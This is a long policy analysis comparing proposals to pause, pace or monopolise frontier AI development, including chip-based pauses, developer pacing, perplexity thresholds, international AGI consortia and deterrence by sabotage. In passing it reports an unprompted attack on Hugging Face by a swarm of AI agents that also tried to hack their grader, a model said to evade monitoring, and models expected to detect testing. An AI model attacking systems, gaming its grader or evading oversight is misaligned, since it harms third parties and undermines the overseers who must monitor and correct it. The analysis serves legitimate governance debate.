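Governments could order this change because advanced chips depend on so few suppliers. One Dutch company makes the lithography machines, and one company makes the mirrors. Refined rare earths come from a limited number of countries, and high-purity quartz comes from a handful of places. Moving one lithography machine takes twenty trucks and three cargo planes, so nobody could ship one discreetly.

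China has come closest to building the whole chain at home, partly because Western export controls left it little choice. Fithian says China can make the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad. He thinks either China or the United States would find it very hard to build a complete chain in secret. If one refused to pause and expanded openly, other countries could slow it a lot but probably not stop it. The full ten-year pause therefore requires both to agree, although Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for a while and might interest China in joining by doing so.

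The record of export controls gives some reason for doubt. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to gaps in enforcement, a fast-growing grey market and developers who adapt their methods to weaker chips, and concludes that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. But the United States imposed those controls on China, whose government wanted the chips. Under the hardwired pause, both governments would be looking for smugglers, so evasion should be harder. The more serious problem is that developers can adapt their methods, because cooperation at the border doesn't prevent this.

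### How long a hardwired pause could last

The authors say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. If GPT-6 Astra took 100,000 chips to train (Fithian's figure) and compute requirements fall threefold each year (the rate MIRI's team use), a developer could match Astra in the same number of months with about 400 chips after five years and two after ten.

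The dangerous system may need more compute than Astra, but even one that needed a hundred times as much would take only about 170 chips after ten years. If the requirement instead halved only every two years, matching Astra would still take about 3,000 chips at the end of the decade, and the larger system would take 300,000. A pause might well slow the fall in the requirement, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. A ten-year pause is believable only if it slows that fall a great deal, or if the dangerous system needs vastly more compute than Astra.

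The old chips matter for the same reason. Inference-only chips would take time to produce in quantity, and until then data centres would have to keep using chips that can train models, with inspectors checking that they weren't used for training. The tools for those checks are unfinished. Fithian is more confident about finding the chips, because businesses keep records of expensive equipment and report it to claim tax deductions. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

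The AI Futures Project expects a census to miss 1.5% of chips, or 15,000 in every million. That is too few to repeat the Astra run in a reasonable time today, but it could be plenty in five years. The project therefore wants states to phase out old chips as replacements arrive, and it concedes in Mint that countries might not sustain the pause without a sufficiently complete census.

The proposal assumes only limited goodwill. Both governments want to pause, but only if each can verify that the other is doing so. The proposal treats this as a repeated game, in which a government that cheats gains now but loses later when the agreement falls apart. That reasoning works if the gains from cheating are modest. A government that believed one secret training run would give it permanent dominance would have no later rounds to worry about. The proposal also acknowledges that policymakers may lack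 the patience for a long pause, and that the owners of the approved models could become monopolists.

### Pacing by the developers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects both a halt and a pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that developers should keep training models but improve them more slowly. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time, unlike current ones, were too weak to teach researchers much about how powerful AI goes wrong.

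Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is that AI progress, he writes, has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second was an attack on the company Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Nobody had asked the agents to attack the company, and they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

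Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei also wants to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and protect models from theft, so that a slowdown doesn't let Beijing overtake the United States.

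In November, Amodei proposed turning these ideas into law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI would build better AI without people. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* (2026).

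Amodei's plan depends on who the dangerous actors are and how far behind they are. It fits a world in which a few companies do all the frontier work, mean well and cut corners mainly because they compete. Slowing progress for a year or two would help in that world if China is at least that far behind or agrees to slow down as well. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* model, a leader that pauses alone has only about twelve months. The export controls are meant to extend the lead, but they also give China a reason to see the slowdown as a way to keep it behind. Amodei is unwilling to offer China the tie that Plan A would.

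Companies can gain from a slowdown too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but the timing suggests that someone other than the leading company should set the pace. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers this objection.

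OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. This reason for a limit is separate from the main fear of MIRI's team, which is that nobody can align a superintelligence.

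OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, performs better than earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring. If evaluators can't see what a model is doing, they can't trust their other safety tests much either. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, which weakened its competitive position, and it wants shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. But it hasn't proposed a number for the first threshold or anyone to enforce it.

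### Perplexity as a measure of danger

To set such limits, developers need something to measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

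$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}.$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki published log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on the company's internal code, and the middle column below shows the corresponding perplexities, assuming he used natural logarithms.

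| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass it until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He considers this urgent because OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems in quick succession once they reached 0.76, and he thinks something similar could happen in research on training methods as soon as 2027.

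Unlike a limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity doesn't become outdated as training gets more efficient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason. Scaling laws also predict perplexity, so a limit on it could stop a training run before it starts.

But perplexity describes only pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same perplexity. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have permitted almost everything OpenAI achieved in that time. This is a severe weakness in a measure of danger, which is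 why both Pachocki and OpenAI want other evaluations alongside perplexity.

Companies would also struggle to compare scores. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* (2026) notes that a fair comparison needs the same test data and the same way of splitting text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total log-loss of 80. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0, about the same gap as between OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs and GPT-3.5. Evaluators could correct for this by dividing the total log-loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, but they would still have to agree on a test text that no company had trained on.

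Another difficulty is that perplexity has a floor, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach it. Evenly spaced limits would then allow increasingly large steps in ability when small steps are most needed.

Limits of this kind work only if developers can choose a stopping point that comes before the danger. Pachocki concedes that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he cannot name the ones he expects next, so he can only recommend stopping before the next range and looking carefully. That is sensible if dangerous abilities arrive gradually, or if tests reveal them before they do damage. It would fail if a model acquired them in one step and hid them. This is a real concern because Pachocki himself expects models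 to become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

### A level that is safe, and enough time

All three designs assume that people can live safely with AI at some level of capability while they prepare for the next. In Plan A, that level is AI as capable as the best human experts, kept under guard. The academics would accept existing models that pass a safety standard, and the developers would accept anything below the next threshold. MIRI's treaty also leaves existing models running, so the disagreement is partly about how capable AI can become before people can no longer live with it safely.

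The attack on Hugging Face complicates the case for all of these proposals. The agents were using models that OpenAI had already trained, so stopping new training would not have prevented the attack. Under the hardwired pause, cheaper and faster inference would let people run many more agents of this kind, and safety would depend on whether the approval standard kept the dangerous ones out. But the attack did little damage, and researchers learned from it. Someone who thinks accidents at this level will stay survivable can reasonably favor stopping at current models to study them.

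The designs also assume that the time they gain will be enough to make the next step safe. Amodei hopes for a year or two, Plan A allows up to about five years, and the hardwired pause aims for ten. Amodei's figure is a judgement about what would greatly reduce the risk, and the two longer ones mostly reflect how long governments could keep an agreement going. None of them is based on an estimate of how hard alignment is. MIRI's team, facing the same uncertainty, set no end date.

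The AI Futures Project included a longer halt, Plan S, among its alternatives, and one of the authors conceded that it might be better than Plan A. In the discussion, a supporter of Plan S suggested that people today could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon, and wanted to spend the extra decades raising human intelligence. The author replied that bringing such enhancement to most people within thirty years was almost impossible. If the supporter is right about alignment, five years of work by billions of AI experts may produce nothing people can safely trust. But if the problem is closer to ordinary engineering, waiting several decades gains little and gives the agreement more time to collapse.

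A wrong guess about how long the research will take would also cause different harm under each design. Under Plan A, development restarts only when researchers are confident in their results, so slow progress would lengthen the pause for as long as the deal survived. OpenAI's thresholds would work in a similar way if somebody enforced them. The hardwired pause can last only while training a dangerous system takes more chips than people can hide, and that period could end before anyone has solved the problem.

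## One authorised international developer

A pause leaves open who should build advanced AI once it ends. One answer is to give the work to a single joint project and forbid everyone else to attempt it. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but they use the name for very different things. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, favours a version but doubts whether the term is worth keeping. Some versions would only add another laboratory to the existing ones, but both proposals below would give the joint project a monopoly.

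### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. Member states would ban all other training runs above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at $10^{24}$ FLOP. They would also restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

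Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly partly because testing a finished model may come too late, since a system can gain dangerous abilities while it is still training. They want people watching every run and ready to abort it, which they think requires bringing the work into one place. Their other reason is competition. They accept that safer designs carry a "safety tax", meaning that these designs can't keep up with ordinary black-box models that get more and more compute. A company that used them would lose to one that didn't, but a developer with no competitors could still use them. *Taking control* (2023) therefore pairs MAGIC with a global compute cap, which would let the consortium do its research without joining a race.

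MAGIC's staff would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4 but easier to understand and provably safe. They would slowly move on to more capable systems if they succeeded, and stop and wait for new evidence if they failed. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and general-purpose systems would come later. Members would share the results, which is easy when the result is information such as a cure for a disease. This would give countries with no say in AI today a reason to join. All members would enforce the ban, but only a small, vetted group would see the most sensitive research.

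Security would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme, with computers cut off from the internet and prison for anyone who leaked. Even some safety research would have to stay secret. If the staff found a way to get today's abilities from a much smaller black-box model, that would improve safety inside MAGIC, but an outsider who applied the method to the largest available model would get a far more powerful one. As evidence that secrets can last, Hausenloy and colleagues point to the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from the public although about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. It is a poor precedent because the Soviet Union, a rival, learned the project's secrets from spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs.

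Narrow systems, such as those for reading medical scans or detecting fraud, would stay legal. Hausenloy and colleagues consider models below the limit largely controllable because people supervise what they do. That was easier to accept in 2023, because developers can now do more with the same compute. At the rate MIRI's team use, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so after three years a developer can achieve with $10^{24}$ FLOP what used to take $2.7 \times 10^{25}$. An unchanged limit would now allow anyone to train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4, which is where MAGIC's own staff were supposed to start. To address this, the paper proposes lowering the limit over time.

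Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of how to get governments to agree. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and build a treaty on them. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, treats political feasibility as the central problem. Its author would support a pause that merged DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI into one project but doesn't expect their heads to agree to it. The author thinks politicians might instead fund a new public laboratory, but that without a pause it would trail the leading developers by two or three generations and do little for safety.

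### A coalition of democracies

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher Will MacAskill at the research organisation Forethought, puts feasibility first. He models the plan on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Other countries could buy shares and join later.

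Members would need the project's approval for any training run above $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s would reach this limit in about four months, so it is close to the scale of today's frontier models. Approval would require oversight to check that the new model could not meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill explains this exception in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He thinks AI becomes hard to manage mainly when it can do AI research itself, because progress then becomes extremely fast. He therefore wants the project to monopolise large runs aimed at that ability, or at other catastrophic ones such as designing pathogens, and leave companies free to build AI for forecasting or negotiating treaties. The boundary would be hard to police because writing software is both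 a large part of AI research and something customers pay for, and because a third party might give a permitted model forbidden abilities through further training.

Unlike MAGIC, whose staff would hold capability back, MacAskill's project would advance it and eventually build superintelligence. It would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. He accepts that this brings AGI sooner. In return, the developer would be far enough ahead to slow down at the critical stage, when AI systems can do research and most of the safety work becomes possible. Training compute grows about 4.5 times a year, so a run three times larger would give the developer an estimated lead of about nine months, and one ten times larger about eighteen.

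MacAskill compares the project with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Where the coalition project is better | Where it is worse |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; likelier to share benefits; pooled resources may bring a larger lead | More bureaucratic, so it may fall behind or make dangerous mistakes; more actors to keep secrets |
| Private companies under regulation | Likelier to gain a monopoly, so less racing and more time for safety; perhaps better security | Concentrates power; less innovation |
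| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict |

He tentatively prefers the coalition, but Forethought published the plan as unfinished work that he doesn't intend to continue. In Forethought's newsletter edition, *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own improvement only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If AI research speeds up only a little, a lead of a few months doesn't become permanent dominance, and several developers can coexist. If customers' demand for reliable products is enough to get systems aligned, companies don't need the extra time a monopoly would give them. Regulated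 private development would then be good enough, and it would concentrate power much less.

Both projects require the same enforcement as a halt. Somebody has to find the chips, detect forbidden training and make holdouts stop. Like a halt, both also assume that a dangerous system needs a lot of compute. They add three assumptions that a halt does not need: that researchers can make the system safe if they are not rushed, that guards can keep its weights secret, and that the people in charge will not abuse it.

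### Trusting whoever holds the monopoly

The question of trust becomes more serious if the researchers succeed at alignment, as MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Somebody then has to decide what the system is aligned to, and the obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final decision. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the board controls something that could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project would in effect be a world government, and it would give power back only if it chose to. How likely this is depends on how fast and how far AI improves itself, and on whether the project needs outsiders to keep going.

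MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that several democratic governments should run the project, because a company's board was never meant to hold political power and members of a coalition can resist any member that turns authoritarian. They prefer democracies to a global body partly because, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. They also argue that representing a hundred million people instead of one ruler multiplies the number represented by $10^8$, while including the rest of humanity adds only about another factor of ten. This calculation overstates how widely the coalition would share power, since a few governments would make the decisions and one of them would have most of the votes.

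Under MacAskill's voting rules, the other shareholders could restrain the United States only on major decisions. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from unapproved frontier training and from aggression against members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Ordinary business needs a simple majority, so the United States could decide it alone. Major decisions, such as what to align the system to and when to release it, need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the two-thirds threshold without anyone else.

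Companies may buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% and those votes lapsed, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 68%, enough to reach two-thirds on its own. Only the requirement for the founders' consent would then restrain it. The draft treaty at the end of the plan omits that requirement, which looks like an oversight but affects the most important rule.

MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a kill switch for all of them. The project would encrypt the model's weights so that only six of the nine founders acting together could unlock them. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key $s$ in a curve with random coefficients,

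$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \dots + a_5x^5,$$

calculated modulo a large prime. Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore $s = f(0)$, while five reveal nothing about it.

The encryption protects stored copies, but operators have to decrypt the model inside a working data centre to use it, so a government that seized the building might get a running copy. The kill switches are meant for that case, but MacAskill thinks the United States might refuse them. A milder variant lets each founder destroy only its own share of the chips, which would leave the American half intact.

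The arrangement would also be provisional. Members would renegotiate it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This is sensible if progress is slow, because people will understand the problem better by then. If progress is fast, the project could dominate everyone long before the five years are over, leaving them nothing to bargain with.

MAGIC helps less here. *Taking control* promises "democratic oversight", but the secrecy that protects MAGIC's research from theft would also hide it from the public. Hadshar and Tom Davidson earlier considered whether the West should merge its AGI projects, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found the answer very unclear, but tentatively guessed that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power.

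The alternative may not spread power widely either. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if a private company builds an aligned superintelligence on the current path, between one and ten people might control it. Control by nine governments is an improvement on that, but it may not be one on control by several companies that keep one another in check.

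### Bureaucracy and leaks

A committee of governments could be too slow to keep its lead or incompetent enough to cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) addresses this by having the United States run the project day to day and letting the other members influence only a few decisions. That should keep the project fast, but partly at the expense of limiting US power, because the coalition would not check the decisions left to the United States.

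A single project may also pursue too few ideas. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise, although that means more sites to guard.

MacAskill expects an international project to leak more secrets than a purely American one, because more countries are involved, but perhaps fewer than private companies, because governments would take a larger part in security. Splitting the key helps protect stored weights against theft, but a researcher could still tell a rival how the training worked. If the project is a year ahead, that knowledge could let the rival close much of the gap.

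### Whether anyone can make it safe

MIRI rejects a joint project for the same reason it rejects licensing. It argues that an international body wouldn't know how to align advanced AI either, so the objection applies even to a project that is fast, trustworthy and perfectly guarded. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares such a project to a team of alchemists, who can no more turn lead into gold than a single alchemist can.

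MAGIC's supporters could reply that the consortium would build nothing stronger until it had proved the current system safe. If the proof never came, MAGIC would stay at GPT-4's level indefinitely, and the proposal would amount to a halt with research continuing at one institute. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the institute would keep to this limit, because its director would have to refuse thousands of proposals over decades while enthusiastic scientists promised a cure for cancer. They recall that the operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test three times before the disastrous fourth, and that NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three delays.

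Both cases are famous because they ended badly. Few people remember the launches that managers cancelled in time, so these cases are weak evidence of how often institutions give in. But an institute that nearly always refuses is still not safe enough if one wrong approval could kill everyone.

MIRI and MacAskill disagree partly about when to start an international project. Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, and MIRI's agreement lists a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the halt. But MIRI would wait until the science exists before authorising anyone to build it, while MacAskill's project would have to produce that science as it went, largely with the help of AI researchers. He thinks people could control or even pay such systems if they were only around human level. The MIRI team call this kind of plan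 an irresponsible gamble.

### Whether China has to be inside

The United States and China could found MAGIC, with the facility in a neutral country such as Singapore. MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it. He would invite China to join later as an ordinary member, and he excludes Taiwan from the founding group to make that easier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) also begins with an American-led partnership of allies and puts agreements with adversaries in its last phase.

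These choices follow from different beliefs about the nearest rival. MAGIC forbids everyone else to develop advanced AI, so it fails if a country as capable as China stays outside and continues developing it. A coalition without China needs a lead long enough to let it pause without being overtaken. If the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, as MIRI's team estimated, a pause of a few months would use up most of the lead unless the larger training runs had extended it.

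The coalition also needs China to prefer its terms to a race. A country that stayed below the training limit would get cheap access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that exceeded the limit would lose all AI-related trade. The promise is the weakest part of the offer, because a project with overwhelming power could break it with impunity. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that the prospect of a world government would make outsiders more likely to steal the weights, cut corners on safety or bomb the data centres. A government that took that prospect seriously would have to act before the project succeeded.

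## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that expects a rival's AI project to end in domination has a reason to sabotage it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this threat to keep the peace, though most planners treat it as a danger to avoid. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper was published. They call the standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which no nuclear power dares attack another because neither would survive.

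The other two parts of their strategy are nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which would make a country stronger in ways that don't threaten its rivals' survival.

### Why rivals would not wait

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a US project to build superintelligence would go through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. The owner of a system that could do world-class research at 100 times human speed could run 10,000 copies of it. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take one year.

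An American project to build superintelligence would endanger China whether or not the Americans kept control of it. If they lost control, the AI would threaten everyone. If they kept control, they might soon have sensors that could find every Chinese submarine, or a missile defence that could stop China from striking back. Chinese leaders would therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they thought a superintelligence could be aligned. This is the argument's main strength, because MAIM can work between governments that fear only each other, while MIRI's treaty needs governments that fear losing control of AI.

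The three authors think that a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards would likely lead to a loss of control, and that governments might run the risk anyway. Before the first atomic test, some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A government afraid of falling behind in AI might accept a risk above 10%.

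### From espionage to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways to stop a project on an escalation ladder:

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, hacking employees' phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre's cooling or power |
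| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power plants |
| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening assets unrelated to AI |

The second step is attractive because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so engineers might mistake sabotage for bad luck. According to the paper, physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

A developer would struggle to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and be hard to cool or expand. Insiders could still sabotage it, and a rival could attack during construction or threaten something else the developer's country values.

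Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM is already the default among the great powers, because states have the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI projects. It requires no signed agreement, only that governments recognise that rivals would stop any bid for dominance before it succeeded.

To keep the standoff stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states explain their escalation ladders to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and prepare more cyberattacks so that they need missiles less. States would also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections would distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, so that no human inspector learned its secrets.

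The authors deny advocating attacks, and they don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that states will eventually jointly run and supervise a slow recursion and share the benefits.

### Why they reject a moratorium

Hendrycks and colleagues call a voluntary moratorium "more an aspiration than a viable plan". In the version they consider, the major powers stop developing AI once tests find dangerous abilities such as hacking. But armed forces want those abilities, and without a way to verify the halt, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, so each would carry on too.

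*Superintelligence strategy a pragmatic path to doom*, a forum post, quotes the line "aspirational, but not a viable plan". Its author finds it odd to dismiss diplomacy while accepting as the default a list of hostile acts that sounds like a hot war. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that describing a danger does not create it. A better objection is that they argue against a weak kind of treaty. They say states will break treaties that aren't backed by force, but MIRI's later draft is backed by force. To reject that draft, they would have to argue that governments won't sign it or that inspectors can't verify compliance.

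*Superintelligence Strategy* also rejects a US government race for superintelligence. It argues that satellites would spot the project's compound, that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and that China would act before the project finished.

### Terrorists need a different policy

Deterrence changes what a government intends to do, so it works only on actors that want to survive and have a lot to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect it to work on terrorists or small pariah states, so they propose taking away these groups' means of doing harm.

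Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. With step-by-step help from AI, a similar group might make an engineered virus, which would keep spreading after the attack.

Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track every resale and inspect the buyers. Updated chips could estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down if someone smuggled them abroad. Developers would guard weights and research ideas, and states would agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills. Filters and identity checks would keep terrorists from misusing the models that companies offer to the public. The proposal relies on several barriers because each is expected to fail at times.

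This part of the strategy assumes that terrorists cannot train a dangerous model with the chips they can get, and that nobody will release one for them to download. MAIM could work perfectly between the United States and China and still not stop terrorists from using a model that was already public.

The two policies also conflict on security, because rival states must be able to get into a developer's systems while terrorists must not. Hendrycks and colleagues propose security that would stop a well-funded terrorist group but not a superpower. They add that shutting out a superpower could take years and drive away the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. Their compromise works only if the best state hackers are far more capable than everyone else, yet Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to give individuals hacking abilities that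 only governments used to have. If that gap closes, no level of security will keep terrorists out while letting rival states in.

The competitiveness part of *Superintelligence Strategy* covers military drones, laws for AI agents and, above all, building chip factories outside Taiwan, because Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips and China might invade it. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that rivals compete in these areas instead of racing for superintelligence. But chips bought for the economy can also run a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, so a rival has to guess what the chips are for.

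### The argument in three premises

Delaney (2025), in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces the deterrence argument to three premises. Oscar Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. He casts the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed, and gives each premise a probability on the condition that the earlier ones hold:

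1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%.

The first premise depends on leaders seeing a rival's lead in AI as a threat to their survival, and seeing it early enough. Delaney expects China to watch American projects closely, but he notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders might also trust their nuclear weapons to protect them. Even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every warhead, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough for a terrible retaliation.

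For the second premise to hold, the dangerous projects must be few, large and visible enough to find and hit, and China must have time to act before the American lead becomes decisive. The damage must also last. Delaney's list of possible attacks ranges from hacking and hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables to missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across the continent and set AI back by years. The mild attacks are by far the most likely but do the least damage.

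A six-month delay is hard to achieve with a mild attack. Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train, so ruining such a run near its end would set the developer back by roughly six months, but only if it had saved no usable copies along the way. Yet six months is short for a regime meant to hold off superintelligence. MIRI's team estimated that the nearest Chinese company was about that far behind, so a single delay to the leader would let China catch up without stopping either country. To hold both back, each would have to keep sabotaging the other or make the threat of sabotage believable.

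The third premise assumes that the United States cannot protect its AI projects by rebuilding in bunkers or spreading training over many sites, and that its leaders value peace more than dominance. China would probably have to restrain its own projects too, since attacking American data centres while racing ahead would invite escalation. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would accept that bargain. He says Russia may have even more reason to attack, but it has less to offer because it can't compete in AI.

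His 25% may understate deterrence, because the second premise, as worded, requires attacks that work. If American leaders expected sabotage and never raced, China would have no need to attack, and MAIM would still have succeeded. The estimate is also sensitive to one analyst's guesses, and raising his probability for each premise to 80% would double it to 51%.

Delaney separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the claim that it should. Whether it should happen depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help alignment, and how bad it would be to share the future with China. Someone who prefers MAIM on these grounds would leave data centres remote and exposed, while someone who prefers an American victory would fortify them and threaten retaliation.

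### Seeing a project in time

Most published criticism concerns the assumptions behind these premises. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM depends on countries observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than the proposal assumes. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) starts from Yudkowsky's earlier call for states to be willing to bomb rogue data centres. Both proposals assume that there is a level of progress that others can detect and interrupt before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI.

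Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what it is computing. AI systems that were automating AI research would largely be writing code and running experiments, which from outside might look like a busy service for customers. A rival would need spies or inspectors inside to tell the difference. If it misjudged the project, it would either act too late or risk attacking a harmless one.

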